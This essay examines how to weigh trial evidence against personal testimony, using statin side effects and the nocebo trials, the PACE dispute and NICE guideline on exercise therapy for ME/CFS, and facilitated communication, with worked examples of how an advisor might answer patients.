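The excess in the first row was calculated from unrounded rates. The evidence is stronger for the two liver findings than for the others, because more intensive regimens produced more abnormal liver tests than less intensive ones. They did not produce significantly more swelling or urine changes, so those two findings may be due to chance. The trials found no significant excess of hepatitis or liver failure, or of the other 62 listed effects, which include memory loss, depression, disturbed sleep and sexual problems.

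Statins also have established harms. Each year they cause myopathy in about one person in 10,000 and its most severe form, rhabdomyolysis, in two or three in 100,000. They moderately increase new diagnoses of diabetes, mostly in people whose blood sugar was already close to the threshold. But an effective dose taken for five years prevents a heart attack, stroke or similar event in about 1 in 10 people who already have vascular disease, and in about 1 in 20 of those who are at increased risk but have not had such an event.

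Reith's team wants regulators to revise the labels. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Statins cause almost none of the side effects listed* (2026), the cardiologist José Luis López Sendón agrees. He finds the regulators' caution understandable, though, because they also have to consider isolated reports of serious harm. Until the labels change, an AI advisor that blames statins for a symptom because the official label lists it may only be repeating old anecdotes.

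### Whether the trials missed people who react badly

Critics of statin trials argue that the participants were unusually healthy. Héctor Bueno, another cardiologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that trials often exclude older people with several illnesses and provide little evidence about interactions with other drugs. But in the 2022 analysis by Reith and colleagues, the relative risk of muscle symptoms was similar in trials devoted to people with diabetes, heart failure or kidney failure. Most of the trials also finished recruiting before statins were in common use, so few people could have declined to join because of a bad experience with them. SAMSON and StatinWISE recruited people who had complained of symptoms. This evidence doesn't settle the question of drug interactions, so a user who takes several medicines should have a pharmacist check the combination.

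Another objection is that trials may have recorded symptoms badly. In the first year, the share of participants reporting muscle symptoms ranged from 1% in one trial to 60.5% in another, depending largely on how actively investigators asked. In a blinded trial, poor recording would affect both groups equally, so it shouldn't create a false difference, though it could hide a real one among unrelated complaints. Reith's team found no sign that the ratio of symptom rates between the statin and placebo groups depended on how many symptoms a trial recorded. StatinWISE investigators asked every patient directly about muscle pain and also found no average difference between statin and placebo.

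A few people may also truly react to the drug even when the average difference is small. Suppose that three of SAMSON's 60 participants scored 18 points higher on atorvastatin than on placebo, while the other 57 scored the same on both. The average difference would be 3 × 18 ÷ 60 = 0.9 points, which is what the trial found. The averages are therefore consistent with the statin making one participant in 20 very ill.

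The individual records suggest that some people do get muscle symptoms from the statin itself, but that they are uncommon. *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* (Howard, Wood and Francis, 2022) identifies one SAMSON participant, number 43, as a possible example. In StatinWISE, the 17 patients whose results pointed to the statin had scored at least one point worse on it than on placebo. Some of them would have done so by chance, and counting the patients who scored at least one point worse on placebo would help to estimate how many. In the large trials, statins caused only about 11 extra reports of muscle symptoms per 1,000 people in the first year, which also limits how common true reactions can be in people new to the drug.

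Reith and colleagues acknowledge, however, that 154,664 people are too few to detect small increases in rare conditions. For a harm that affects one statin user in 100,000 and hardly ever occurs in anyone else, a careful case report may be better evidence than all 23 trials.

### Trials in a single patient

SAMSON and StatinWISE were collections of *n-of-1 trials*, in which a single patient takes the treatment and a placebo for several periods each, in random order. An n-of-1 trial estimates the treatment's effect on that patient, rather than the average effect that ordinary trials estimate. Repetition makes the result informative. Suppose someone spends four months on a statin and four on placebo, and the four statin months are the worst. If the statin were no worse than placebo, there would be a 1 in 70 chance of this happening.

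The method works when the underlying condition is fairly stable, the effect starts and stops quickly, and patients can't tell the placebo from the drug. Muscle aches that begin within two weeks of starting a statin fit well. A sore throat doesn't, because it will be gone before the second round, and diabetes doesn't, because it takes too long to develop. The method also doesn't suit drugs that patients can recognize by taste or sensation. Nobody should use it to test a dangerous reaction, and SAMSON excluded people who had had one. It also takes patience, as the dropouts from StatinWISE show.

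The main practical obstacle is that patients and doctors can't normally get matching placebos. Herrett's team would like clinics to offer ready-made trial packs. Without one, a patient can still agree on a schedule with the prescriber, such as alternating a month on the tablets with a month off, and score their symptoms every evening. They have to fix the dates in advance so that the patient doesn't choose when to stop or restart based on how they feel that day.

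SAMSON's individual records show what such a diary could reveal. Participant 10 had severe symptoms all year, whether or not they took tablets, so the tablets were not making them worse. Participant 53, who had previously found statins intolerable, had almost no symptoms in any month, so the earlier symptoms were probably from a passing illness. Both patterns would show up without a placebo. Participant 45 felt worse on both the statin and the placebo, which at home would have looked like a reaction to the statin. An unblinded test can therefore give good evidence that the statin is not to blame, but much weaker evidence that it is.

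If a patient remains convinced that a statin is causing symptoms, a common piece of advice is to agree to a short break from it. Carlos Guijarro, a Spanish physician quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests this and expects the break to disprove the link in most cases. It will if the symptoms continue. But this advice calls for care. In SAMSON, symptom scores often fell within days of stopping placebo, so in many patients a single break could seem to confirm the link.

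### What to tell someone whose legs ache

Suppose a 62-year-old man tells an advisor that his thighs have ached since he started atorvastatin three weeks ago and asks whether he should stop taking it.

The advisor should first ask about severe pain, marked weakness and dark urine. These can be signs of rhabdomyolysis, and anyone who has them needs medical help the same day. A blood test for creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle, can show whether the muscles are breaking down.

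If he has none of these, the advisor can accept that his legs ache and say that the statin is a possible cause but not the most likely one. In the trials, statins caused about 1 in 15 reports of muscle symptoms in the first year, or 1 in 10 at high doses. The timing hardly changes this, because the ratio for the first three months was 1.08, almost the same as for the whole year. The advisor should ask about new exercise, other medicines and thyroid disease, any of which might explain the ache or make a true reaction more likely.

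The advisor should not call the pain imaginary. A nocebo symptom has a physical basis, and Howard and colleagues compare it to the sweating and palpitations of someone threatened by an armed robber. The advisor also can't tell from a conversation whether this man's ache is a nocebo effect, a strained muscle or a true reaction to the statin, and the trials provide only odds for people like him.

It also shouldn't urge him to stop the drug without talking to whoever prescribed it. Stopping could lead to a heart attack or stroke years later, which he would never connect with the decision. After claims in 2012 and 2013 that statins caused side effects in about a fifth of patients, more than 200,000 people in Britain stopped taking them within six months, according to an estimate cited by Reith and colleagues. That could lead to 2,000 to 6,000 avoidable heart attacks, strokes and similar events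 over ten years. For mild symptoms, the 2022 analysis recommends continuing the statin while looking for other causes.

The advisor shouldn't insist that he put up with the pain either. If it keeps him awake, that matters whatever the cause, and he is best placed to judge how much. The prescriber can check his blood, plan a break with fixed dates, or try another drug such as ezetimibe, which lowers cholesterol in a different way. He could start scoring the ache every evening now, so that the prescriber has a record as well as his memory of a bad week.

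## Exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome

Participants in the statin trials couldn't tell the drug from a placebo, so researchers could separate the drug's effects from people's expectations. People always know when they are doing an exercise programme, which is one reason experts still disagree about exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome. Trials have mostly found modest benefits and little sign of harm, but many patients say the therapy made them much worse.

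Chronic fatigue syndrome, also known as myalgic encephalomyelitis or ME/CFS, is a disabling long-term condition of unknown cause. People with it have severe fatigue, unrefreshing sleep and trouble thinking clearly, and many have muscle pain. No test can confirm the diagnosis. Its most distinctive symptom is *post-exertional malaise*, a worsening of symptoms after physical or mental effort that would once have been easy. It often starts hours or days after the effort and can last for weeks.

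In graded exercise therapy (GET), a patient finds a level of activity they can manage and then gradually increases it. The original theory was that patients stay ill because inactivity has made them unfit, not because of a major disease process. On this theory, being unfit makes ordinary exertion feel like illness, so patients avoid it and become even less fit. If that is right, more exercise should break the cycle. But if patients are right that going beyond their limits makes them relapse, GET could harm them.

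### The PACE trial

PACE was the largest trial of GET. According to *Recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome after treatments given in the PACE trial* (2013), it recruited 641 patients from six specialist clinics in England and Scotland and randomly assigned them to four groups. All four groups received care from a specialist doctor, and three also had up to 15 sessions of either GET, cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) or pacing. CBT addressed patients' fears about activity, while pacing taught them to stay within the energy they had. *The planning, implementation and publication of a complex intervention trial* explains that the investigators added pacing because members of Action for ME, a patient charity, had rated it the most helpful approach. The charity's chief executive also helped to manage the trial.

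The main outcomes after a year were patients' own ratings of their fatigue and physical function. Both improved more with GET and CBT than with pacing or medical care alone. But the investigators reported rates of improvement and recovery using definitions that were easier to meet than those set in advance in White, Sharpe and colleagues' *Protocol for the PACE trial* (2007). Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues recalculated the rates in *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* (2018), using data released under freedom of information law. Tom Kindlon works with an Irish patient association, so patients' representatives contributed analysis as well as testimony.

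| Outcome after one year | GET | CBT | Medical care alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved, published definition | 61% | 59% | 45% |
| Improved, original definition | 21% | 20% | 10% |
| Recovered, published definition | 22% | 22% | 7% |
| Recovered, original definition | 4% | 7% | 3% |

The new definition of recovery is harder to defend. The investigators lowered the required physical function score from 85 to 60 out of 100, although patients needed a score of 65 or less to enter the trial. A patient could therefore start at 65, get worse, finish at 60 and still meet that part of the definition.

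Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019) defend the changes on behalf of the investigators in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*. They say that the trial's oversight committees approved the new scoring of the main outcomes before anyone analysed the data, and that GET and CBT do better under any of the definitions. They prefer their own recovery criteria partly because the resulting rates match their clinical experience, which is a weak reason for changing a definition after a trial has finished.

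The two sides also disagree about whether chance could explain the stricter improvement rates. The p-values were 0.010 for GET and 0.015 for CBT. Researchers who make several comparisons often divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Wilshire and colleagues counted six, which gives a threshold of 0.008 that neither therapy meets. Sharpe and colleagues say two is more appropriate, which gives a threshold of 0.025 that both meet. Either way, the best estimate is that about 10 more patients in every 100 improved with each therapy. The reanalysis shrinks the benefit but doesn't remove it, and it leaves little support for the claim that a fifth of patients recovered.

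A more basic problem is that patients knew which treatment they were getting and then rated their own symptoms. The manual for the GET group called GET "one of the most effective therapy strategies currently known". In SAMSON, expectation alone nearly doubled people's symptom scores, and it could plausibly lower them too. Sharpe and colleagues reply that patients in the pacing group had as much attention from therapists and beforehand found their treatment about as credible as GET, yet did no better than those who had medical care alone. That is good evidence that attention and initial hopes don't explain the result. But it doesn't rule out that what therapists told patients over the following months affected the result, because only GET and CBT encouraged patients to see their symptoms as less threatening.

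More objective measures showed little benefit. The GET group walked about 30 metres farther in six minutes than the group that had medical care alone, but more than a quarter of each group didn't complete the test. Wilshire and colleagues found no differences in fitness, days lost from work or disability benefits.

About two and a half years after the trial began, the groups no longer differed in fatigue or physical function. The investigators note that many patients in the other groups had received CBT or GET by then. Wilshire and colleagues looked only at people who had received no further therapy and still found no difference. But this subset included 75% of respondents from the GET group and only 43% from the medical care group, so the comparison was no longer randomized. PACE is reasonable evidence that GET made some patients feel modestly better after a year, but weak evidence that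 it made them fitter or that the benefit lasted.

### Reports of harm

Patient surveys have had very different results. Geraghty, Hann and Kurtev (2017) analysed a survey of 1,428 patients by the ME Association, another charity, and compared it with earlier surveys. Depending on the survey, 54% to 74% of people who had tried GET reported a negative response.

Surveys like these mostly reach people in touch with patient organisations, who then choose whether to answer. Suppose GET made 22% of patients worse, and those patients were ten times as likely as the others to respond. Then 74% of respondents would report getting worse. The real difference in response rates is unknown, so the figure can't show how common harm is, though even 22% would be a serious problem. Surveys also can't show how many people would have deteriorated without GET.

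Trials can estimate how often graded exercise therapy (GET) causes harm because they have comparison groups. White, Abbey and colleagues (2023), in *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence*, cite a meta-analysis of harms in all ten published trials of GET. Patients assigned to GET were no more likely than the comparison groups to withdraw from treatment or to rate their overall health as worse. However, 11% of them dropped out of follow-up, compared with 7% in the comparison groups. Even if GET had harmed all of the extra dropouts, that would be only 4 patients in 100.

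In PACE, 8% of the GET group had a serious adverse event such as a hospital admission, compared with 4% of those who had medical care alone. Wilshire and colleagues call this difference significant, but with about 160 people in each group, it amounts to roughly 13 people compared with 6 or 7, which could easily be chance.

Sharpe and colleagues suggest that survey respondents may differ from trial participants, or that therapists outside trials may have increased activity too quickly. PACE also recruited people with mild to moderate illness who could attend a clinic. Careful GET could therefore be fairly safe for them, while less careful treatment harmed sicker people. This would explain both sets of findings, but it needs testing, and it wouldn't excuse the harm done outside trials.

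Some patients' reports are also stronger evidence than others. A patient who has relapsed within a day or two of exertion dozens of times has had repeated, quick feedback, as the Cumbrian farmers had about grazing. That patient's report is stronger evidence than one from someone who blames a single course of GET for years of decline. A survey that records only whether GET made people worse combines the two kinds of claim.

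### The 2021 guideline

The best-known review of the trials comes from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews. In 2019, Cochrane concluded from eight trials that exercise therapy "probably has a positive effect on fatigue" compared with usual care or passive therapies. It promised a full update that year but cancelled the project in December 2024 and left the 2019 conclusion in place.

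NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England, came to a different decision from much of the same evidence. Its 2007 guideline recommended GET and CBT for mild or moderate ME/CFS. For the new guideline, NICE's *Evidence reviews for the non-pharmacological management of ME/CFS* (2021) covered 55 studies of non-drug treatments. NICE didn't use Cochrane's pooled results because they combined different kinds of exercise and different comparison groups.

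NICE's reviewers rated the evidence for graded exercise therapy (GET) as low or very low certainty under GRADE. They lowered the rating for risk of bias when patients knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own symptoms. They also lowered it for indirectness when a trial had not required participants to have post-exertional malaise, since some might have had another kind of fatigue. They used only the longest follow-up from each study, which excluded the benefits that the PACE trial reported at one year.

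NICE's *Myalgic encephalomyelitis (or encephalopathy)/chronic fatigue syndrome* explains that its committee weighed the trials and patients' accounts alongside its own members' experience. The committee included people with ME/CFS as well as clinicians. It considered a separate review of patients' experiences of treatment and heard from an expert witness who complained that researchers applied different standards of evidence to drug and non-drug treatments. The committee gave reports of harm as a reason for requiring a specialist physiotherapist to oversee any exercise programme.

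Under the guideline, clinicians should not offer GET, which it defines as finding a baseline and then making fixed increases in activity. It also rules out exercise as a cure, general fitness programmes, and programmes based on the theory that lack of fitness and avoidance of exercise keep patients ill. Patients who want to try exercise can still have a personalised programme that starts below their usual level of activity, holds steady for a time and then moves up or down with their symptoms. Clinicians can still offer CBT to help people manage symptoms, but not as a cure.

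*Turning a Corner in ME/CFS Research* quotes a November 2020 draft of the guideline that rejected exercise therapy as a "treatment or cure", whereas the final version rejects it only as a "cure". NICE postponed publication in August 2021 after objections, and released the guideline that October. *Anger over exercise advice in chronic fatigue syndrome* reports that three clinicians resigned from the committee in protest. NICE had removed a fourth member over conflicts of interest that involved commenting to patients on the issues.

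### The critics' case and NICE's reply

White and colleagues, a group of 51 specialists, accuse NICE of eight errors. The group includes several PACE investigators and Paul Glasziou, who helped devise the rule for judging when a treatment needs no randomised trial. Barry, Kelley and colleagues replied in *NICE guideline on ME/CFS* (2024). Peter Barry and one co-author had led the guideline committee, and the other two work for NICE, so both sides were defending their own work. SNT Gatchaman posted long extracts from the reply on Science for ME, a patient forum, in *NICE guideline on ME/CFS* (2024).

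The critics' strongest point is that NICE used only the longest follow-up, so it judged PACE on results collected after many patients had changed treatment. Barry and colleagues reply that the committee set this rule before seeing the evidence, and that long-term results matter most in a long-term illness. This is a good defence against the charge of picking convenient results. But a benefit that lasts a year can be worth having, and the committee could have considered both sets of results.

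On the definition of the illness, White and colleagues say that about 85% of participants in eight CBT trials had post-exertional malaise, and that the benefits were similar for those with and without it. Barry and colleagues reply with a study in which 85% of the people who met one of the older definitions were healthy people with mild fatigue. But that figure is a poor guide to PACE, which recruited disabled patients from specialist clinics. Some doubt about who took part in the trials is reasonable, but it seems too small to explain the results.

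The two sides disagree about what graded exercise therapy (GET) is. White and colleagues say they found no trial that prescribed fixed increases, and quote instructions to wait until symptoms settle before doing more. Barry and colleagues cite the PACE therapists' manual, which suggested adding 20% to the duration of exercise and told patients whose symptoms flared up to stay at the same level. *The PACE Trial's GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature* (2025) also uses the manual to defend NICE, so it adds to the argument about old trials but provides no new patient data. Both descriptions are partly right, because therapists planned the increases but negotiated when to make them. NICE's own programme differs mainly in cutting activity back after a flare-up, though at least one trial in NICE's review also reduced the intensity of exercise when symptoms got worse. Calling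 all these programmes "GET" hides a difference that could matter a great deal for safety.

White and colleagues also object that NICE preferred surveys and interviews to trials when judging harm. Barry and colleagues reply that the trials reported harms poorly, and an American review from 2022, which the critics cite, reached the same conclusion. Poor reporting is a reason to doubt the trials' reassuring results on harm and to pay attention to patients' accounts, but it doesn't make those accounts a reliable measure of how often harm occurs.

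NICE was more lenient towards energy management, a form of pacing, which it recommended mainly because of the committee's experience. Barry and colleagues admit that evidence of benefit is lacking but say there is no sign of harm. Their argument is sensible if GET might be dangerous and pacing is safe. But if GET does help some patients, the critics are right to count the harm of withholding it from them.

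The American review rated the evidence as low, much as NICE had, but still found small to moderate average benefits from exercise therapy and CBT. The rating therefore didn't settle what to recommend. The committee had to weigh an uncertain benefit against an uncertain harm, and experts and patients could reasonably disagree about how to do so. The ME Association's *ME/CFS NICE guideline* welcomes the result and says the professional body for ME/CFS specialists supports it too. Four medical royal colleges, however, wanted existing personalised programmes to continue.

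### When doubting a patient is unjust

Many patients see the dispute as a matter of respect as well as evidence. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2025), an analysis of social media posts, quotes someone who accused the PACE trial of "completely ignoring the patient voice". The accusation is unfair, because a patient charity helped to design the trial, but the complaint has a long history.

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker gave one form of it a name. *Testimonial injustice* occurs when a listener gives someone's word less credibility than it deserves because of prejudice about the kind of person they are. Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd later applied the idea to illness. Their argument has roughly five steps:

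1. Ill people know things about their illness that others can't easily observe.
2. Listeners should give them as much credibility as their knowledge and honesty deserve.
3. Common stereotypes portray ill people as confused, overemotional or preoccupied with their symptoms.
4. Some clinicians therefore believe them less, without evidence that the particular patient is unreliable.
5. This wrongs patients, and it also deprives clinicians of information they need.

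The first two steps are hard to reject, as long as "things about their illness" doesn't mean everything about it. The third and fourth are factual claims that could be true of one clinic and false of another. They have some support for ME/CFS, since even White and colleagues agree that health professionals may not take patients seriously enough.

The original theory behind GET also made patients' reports easy to dismiss. It predicted that patients would mistake normal tiredness for illness, so a patient's report that exercise had made them ill could seem to confirm it. If a theory predicts the same complaint whether or not the treatment does harm, the complaint can't test the theory. Dismissing such a report isn't necessarily prejudice, because people do misread their symptoms, as the placebo tablets in SAMSON showed for some participants. But a clinician who assumes the same about an ME/CFS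 patient without comparable evidence is much closer to what Fricker describes.

One objection is that a clinician can believe a patient's symptoms without believing the patient's theory of what caused them, as when a patient blames statins for aching legs. Doubting the theory is not unjust if the clinician applies the same standard to everyone, including a doctor who is sure that graded exercise therapy works because several patients got better.

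The objection is correct, but it can be taken too far. "Exertion makes me relapse" describes a pattern the patient may have seen many times, rather than a bare symptom or a grand theory. It deserves more belief than a guess about the biology behind it, and a clinician who dismissed it as just a theory would make the same mistake as before. Fricker's argument is a reason to correct unfair doubt, but it doesn't show that a patient's explanation is right.

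### How guideline panels could test experience

In the BMJ in November 2024, Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues argued that guideline panels can learn things from patients' stories that they can't learn from questionnaires, but must be able to question those stories like other evidence. Haveyoutriedyoga (2024) posted extracts from the article on Science for ME, in *Patient involvement in developing clinical guidelines*. Few people want to cross-examine someone who has just described a distressing experience, so panels may raise their doubts after the patient has left the room. Greenhalgh's team proposes open discussion in which everyone, including the patient, can respond. It also warns that some patient organisations have much more money and influence than others, and that their positions can reflect vested interests.

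Members of the forum were critical, though they spoke for themselves and not for patient organisations. One agreed that patients are the authority on what an experience is like but much less reliable about what caused it, yet thought that patients on the NICE committee had understood evidence about causes better than the medical experts. Another accused Greenhalgh of hypocrisy for ignoring patients' criticisms of her own work. Both replies are fair reminders that doctors' experience needs the same scrutiny as patients' testimony, and that patients can do the scrutinising, but neither shows that panels should leave testimony unexamined.

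Guideline panels often hear from very few patients. *The Extent and Nature of Lived Experience Engagement* (Synnot, MacPherson and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 Australian guidelines and found that 108 had involved people with lived experience, but 61 of those had involved only one person. One patient can explain what an illness is like, but can't represent both people who improved with a treatment and people who got worse.

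Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman, in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines* (2019), suggest a more systematic method that separates what an expert has seen from what the expert concludes. "I had prostate cancer detected by screening and am alive ten years later" is evidence, while "screening saved my life" is an opinion. For a guideline on a rare clotting disorder, they asked specialists to record on a structured form how many patients they had treated and how large the effects seemed to be. They then combined the answers, treated them like a case series and rated the certainty as very low. They expect this to reduce the influence of confident experts, because the panel can see how little evidence supports some opinions.

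Schünemann and colleagues count patients as experts, so the method could extend to them. People with ME/CFS could report on a form who supervised the programme, how quickly activity increased, and what they could do in an ordinary week before and afterwards. They could also report whether the same reaction had followed other exertion, and what else had changed at the time. These details would show, for example, whether most of the harm came from programmes that ignored flare-ups.

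But a specialist can report on 100 patients, including those who did well, whereas most patients can report only on themselves. If a charity sent the form to its members, the answers would have the same selection problem as the existing surveys. To avoid this, clinics would need to give the form to everyone they refer for exercise therapy, before treatment and again a year later, and follow up those who stop attending. This would not provide a comparison group, but it would give a much better estimate of how many people get worse.

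### Describing a dispute that is still open

Suppose a woman with ME/CFS tells an advisor that a gym instructor wants her to walk 10% farther every week. The last few times she increased her walking, she spent three days in bed. She asks whether she should keep going.

The advisor should tell her not to follow the plan. The experts' dispute is about supervised therapy and hardly affects this answer, because NICE and its critics agree that simply telling patients to exercise more can make them worse. Replying that "experts disagree about exercise" would make a fairly clear answer seem disputed. Her own record is also good evidence about how she reacts, and the advisor should give it more weight than the average result of a trial.

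If she then asks whether supervised GET might help, the dispute does matter. An AI advisor would create a false balance if it presented "GET cures a fifth of patients" and "GET harms three-quarters of patients" as the two sides, because the evidence supports neither claim. It would also convey false certainty if it told her that researchers have debunked GET or that trials have proved it safe.

A better answer would say that in the largest trial, about 10 to 16 more patients in every 100 reported improvement with graded exercise therapy (GET) than with medical care alone, depending on the definition of improvement. The patients knew which treatment they were getting, and the advantage had disappeared by the later follow-up. Many patients report serious relapses, and nobody has a reliable figure for how often GET causes them. NICE advises against programmes with fixed increases in exercise,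 but some specialists think it misjudged the evidence. The advisor can add that it thinks GET is likely to help some patients modestly, is unlikely to bring about recovery, and is probably riskier for someone who has relapsed after small increases.

She can then weigh the risk for herself. Suppose she values an improvement at 10 and rates the harm of a lasting relapse at 50. If GET gave her an extra 10% chance of improving, it would be worth trying only if the chance of a lasting relapse were below 2%, and the trials can't show that the risk is that low for someone with her history. The flexible programme NICE describes, with a specialist physiotherapist and an agreement to cut back after any flare-up, would be a safer way to try being more active.

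Another user might say that GET gave them their life back. The advisor should believe that they recovered and not tell them GET couldn't have helped. It should also explain that some people improve without GET, and that the user's recovery is not a good reason to urge it on a friend who gets worse after every walk.

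## Facilitated communication

Patients who say that exercise made them worse are at least speaking for themselves. In facilitated communication, thousands of first-person messages seemed to come from disabled people but, as far as tests could show, came from their helpers, and believing those messages did serious harm.

Facilitated communication is meant for people with little or no speech. A facilitator supports the person's hand, wrist or arm while they point to letters on a board or keyboard. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* traces the method to Rosemary Crossley's work in Australia in the 1970s and 1980s with teenagers who had cerebral palsy. Supporters believed that many such people had normal minds but couldn't control their bodies. According to *Perspective*, an article by supporters, the original aim was to withdraw the physical help as the typist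 improved.

The method reached the United States around 1990 and spread quickly, because people nobody had thought could read were suddenly typing sentences. In 1991, staff at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, adopted it after three of them trained through Syracuse University. Soon 25 autistic people there were typing with help. The staff decided to run the centre's first controlled test, expecting to prove that the method worked.

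### The test with two pictures

Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz published the results in 1993. SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts* reproduces their summary, and *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a post on a website critical of the method, describes the study in detail. The team chose the centre's 12 most competent typists, nine of whom reportedly regularly typed full sentences. Their nine helpers all firmly believed in the method.

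The helpers got the typists used to the room beforehand, chose pictures of familiar objects, kept the sessions short and allowed breaks. A screen stopped each person from seeing the other's picture. The typist was asked to name the object in their own picture. The table shows how the test worked, with a cup and a key as examples.

| Typist sees | Helper sees | Helper touches typist? | What an answer would show |
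|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | Nothing | Yes | "Cup" must come from the typist |
| Cup | Nothing | No | "Cup" shows the typist can do it alone |
| Cup | Cup | Yes | "Cup" could come from either |
| Cup | Key | Yes | "Cup" points to the typist, "key" to the helper |

Judges who didn't know the method scored the answers from 180 trials and found none that clearly named the picture on the typist's own card. When the typist and helper saw different pictures, the only pictures named correctly were those the helper had seen.

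Supporters object that autistic people may struggle to find words under pressure. That could explain silence or wrong answers, but not why a typist who saw a cup would type "key" when the helper saw a key. If a helper who controlled the typing typed the name of the helper's own picture half the time, and a typist in control typed it by chance once in 50 tries, each such answer would multiply the odds that the helper is in control by 25.

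Twelve people at one centre are too few to generalise from, but other researchers got the same result. Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues tested 21 people in 1993, with helpers who could neither see nor hear the questions. None showed any unexpected ability to read or communicate, even after 20 hours of training. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Controversial spelling therapy gets a new read from RFK Jr.’s team* (2026) reports that within a few years dozens of experiments had shown that the helpers were doing the spelling. A 2018 review found no evidence that typists could identify words or objects without their helpers.

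A later paper, *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text*, complicates this slightly. It compared the language of facilitated texts and found traces of both the typist's style and the helper's. The paper concludes that the typist is not linguistically passive, but acknowledges that the method can't show who supplied the content. A helper might also unintentionally write in a different style for each typist.

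### How helpers wrote without knowing it

The helpers at O.D. Heck guided the typing without realizing it. This happened through the *ideomotor effect*, in which people make small, unintended movements in line with what they expect. The same effect moves the pointer on a Ouija board. A helper who has felt the typist's finger go to D and then O expects G. The helper's hand gives way a little when the finger drifts towards G and resists a little when it drifts elsewhere, and the helper feels this as the typist's own pull.

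The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued in an article called "Clever Hands" that helpers who believe in the method are more likely to produce the text themselves without realizing it. Belief also makes this harder to detect. A helper's main feedback is the text, and text the helper produces will usually make sense and sound like the person the helper imagines. Wheeler's team pointed out that messages produced by the method were unlikely to contain much evidence against it.

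More practice therefore improved fluency and confidence but not accuracy. In the study by Eberlin's team, 20 hours of training made no difference to the test results, yet some helpers reported new abilities in their typists during that time. Like the doctor who spread typhoid while predicting it, they mistook their own influence for confirmation.

Surprising messages did not settle whether the typist or the helper was writing. Helpers often say that a typist has told them something they didn't know, but if this is an opinion or a private memory, nobody can check it. A name or fact that the helper has never come across would be much better evidence, and the picture test checks whether the typist can provide one.

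### The harm

In 1992, lawyers asked Howard Shane, a communication specialist at Boston Children's Hospital, to examine the case of Betsy Wheaton, an autistic 16-year-old. Messages typed with a facilitator had accused her father and brother of sexually abusing her. The Oman Observer's *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that Shane showed Wheaton and her facilitator pictures that didn't always match, and that every correct answer named what the facilitator had seen.

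There were many other false accusations. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, some were against fathers or others who doubted the method. Helpers could make these accusations without malice, because a helper who suspects abuse and is unknowingly writing the answers will find the suspicion confirmed in what looks like the victim's own words.

The typists were harmed too, though less visibly. If a helper answers for a man who can't speak, the man may lose what influence he had, because people around him attend to the board instead of his gestures, refusals and moods. The helper may end up choosing where the man lives and what treatment he gets. This problem affected even the consent for the O.D. Heck study. The typists all agreed to take part, but they did so through their helpers, so the researchers sensibly also got permission from parents, guardians or a committee.

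The method also takes time away from others that a person can use alone, such as picture cards or a tablet that speaks when they touch a symbol. Amy Lutz, a historian of medicine whose autistic son speaks very little, told KFF Health News, which produced The Philadelphia Inquirer's article, that spelling with a helper "turns someone like my son into a puppet".

### Whose experience people believed

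Supporters were relying on the lived experience of helpers and families, though they thought they were listening to disabled people at last. A helper knew what it felt like to hold a moving hand, and a mother knew that she had watched her son's finger touch the letters and how she felt when she read them. These experiences were real, but neither person could tell from them who had chosen the letters, which is a question about cause.

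People still confuse seeing a message spelled out with knowing who composed it. The aunt of a 22-year-old woman who spells on a letterboard told the New York Times, "We don't need data to know that it's real." She is a good witness to what happened in the room, but she can't find out who is composing the messages by watching more sessions.

Supporters often see a demand for tests as disrespectful, and disabled people have good reason to resent being doubted. But the argument about testimonial injustice concerns a speaker who is given too little credibility, so it applies only once the speaker is known. If the helper is the author, believing the message gives the helper the credibility that belongs to the disabled person.

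Advisors get many reports on another person's behalf, from parents of babies, carers of people with dementia and relatives who interpret for a patient. These reports are often excellent evidence. If a daughter says that her father, who no longer speaks, has stopped eating and flinches when anyone moves his left leg, an advisor should take her report very seriously. But if she says "He's telling me he wants to stop his tablets", she is combining what she saw with her interpretation of it. The advisor should then ask what he did, and whether someone who didn't know her interpretation would read it the same way.

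### Letterboards

In the newer methods, the helper holds the letterboard instead of the typist's arm. Soma Mukhopadhyay brought the Rapid Prompting Method to the United States in 2001, after teaching her autistic son Tito to communicate. Elizabeth Vosseller later developed a very similar method, Spelling to Communicate, which has more than 900 practitioners in 31 countries.

In these methods, the helper doesn't touch the client but can still move the board, prompt, or stop at the right letter. Supporters argue that the lack of touch means the methods have nothing to do with facilitated communication. The New York Times reporter watched Mukhopadhyay tap under the board and lean toward a letter as a client spelled. Both founders acknowledge that a partner can steer the answers.

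Tito is the supporters' best case because he went on to write and type on his own. His case is strong evidence that some people who don't speak have far more language than others assume. But Mukhopadhyay says that only about 15 of the thousands of people she has worked with, less than 1%, learned to write or type alone. Tito's case doesn't show that the rest are choosing the words they spell with a partner.

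The most cited study in favour is an eye-tracking experiment that Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, published in 2020. Spellers tended to look at a letter shortly before pointing to it, and Jaswal concluded that they were spelling their own thoughts. In The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*, John Damaio, who studies occupational therapy, wonders why people don't accept this as proof of authorship. It isn't proof because a cue from the partner could guide the speller's eyes as well as their finger. The study is decent evidence that spellers aim at letters rather than pointing at random, but it doesn't show who picked the letters. Asking the speller to name a picture hidden from the partner would test that.

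*Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (Schlosser, Shane and colleagues, 2026) looked for studies that tested who was writing the messages. The Transmitter reports that the search found 5,856 publications mentioning the methods, none of which adequately tested authorship. An earlier search had found 108 publications and no adequate tests. Jaswal objects that the review's criteria were too narrow and left out eye-tracking and analyses of style. That describes the criteria fairly, but those methods don't establish who wrote the messages.

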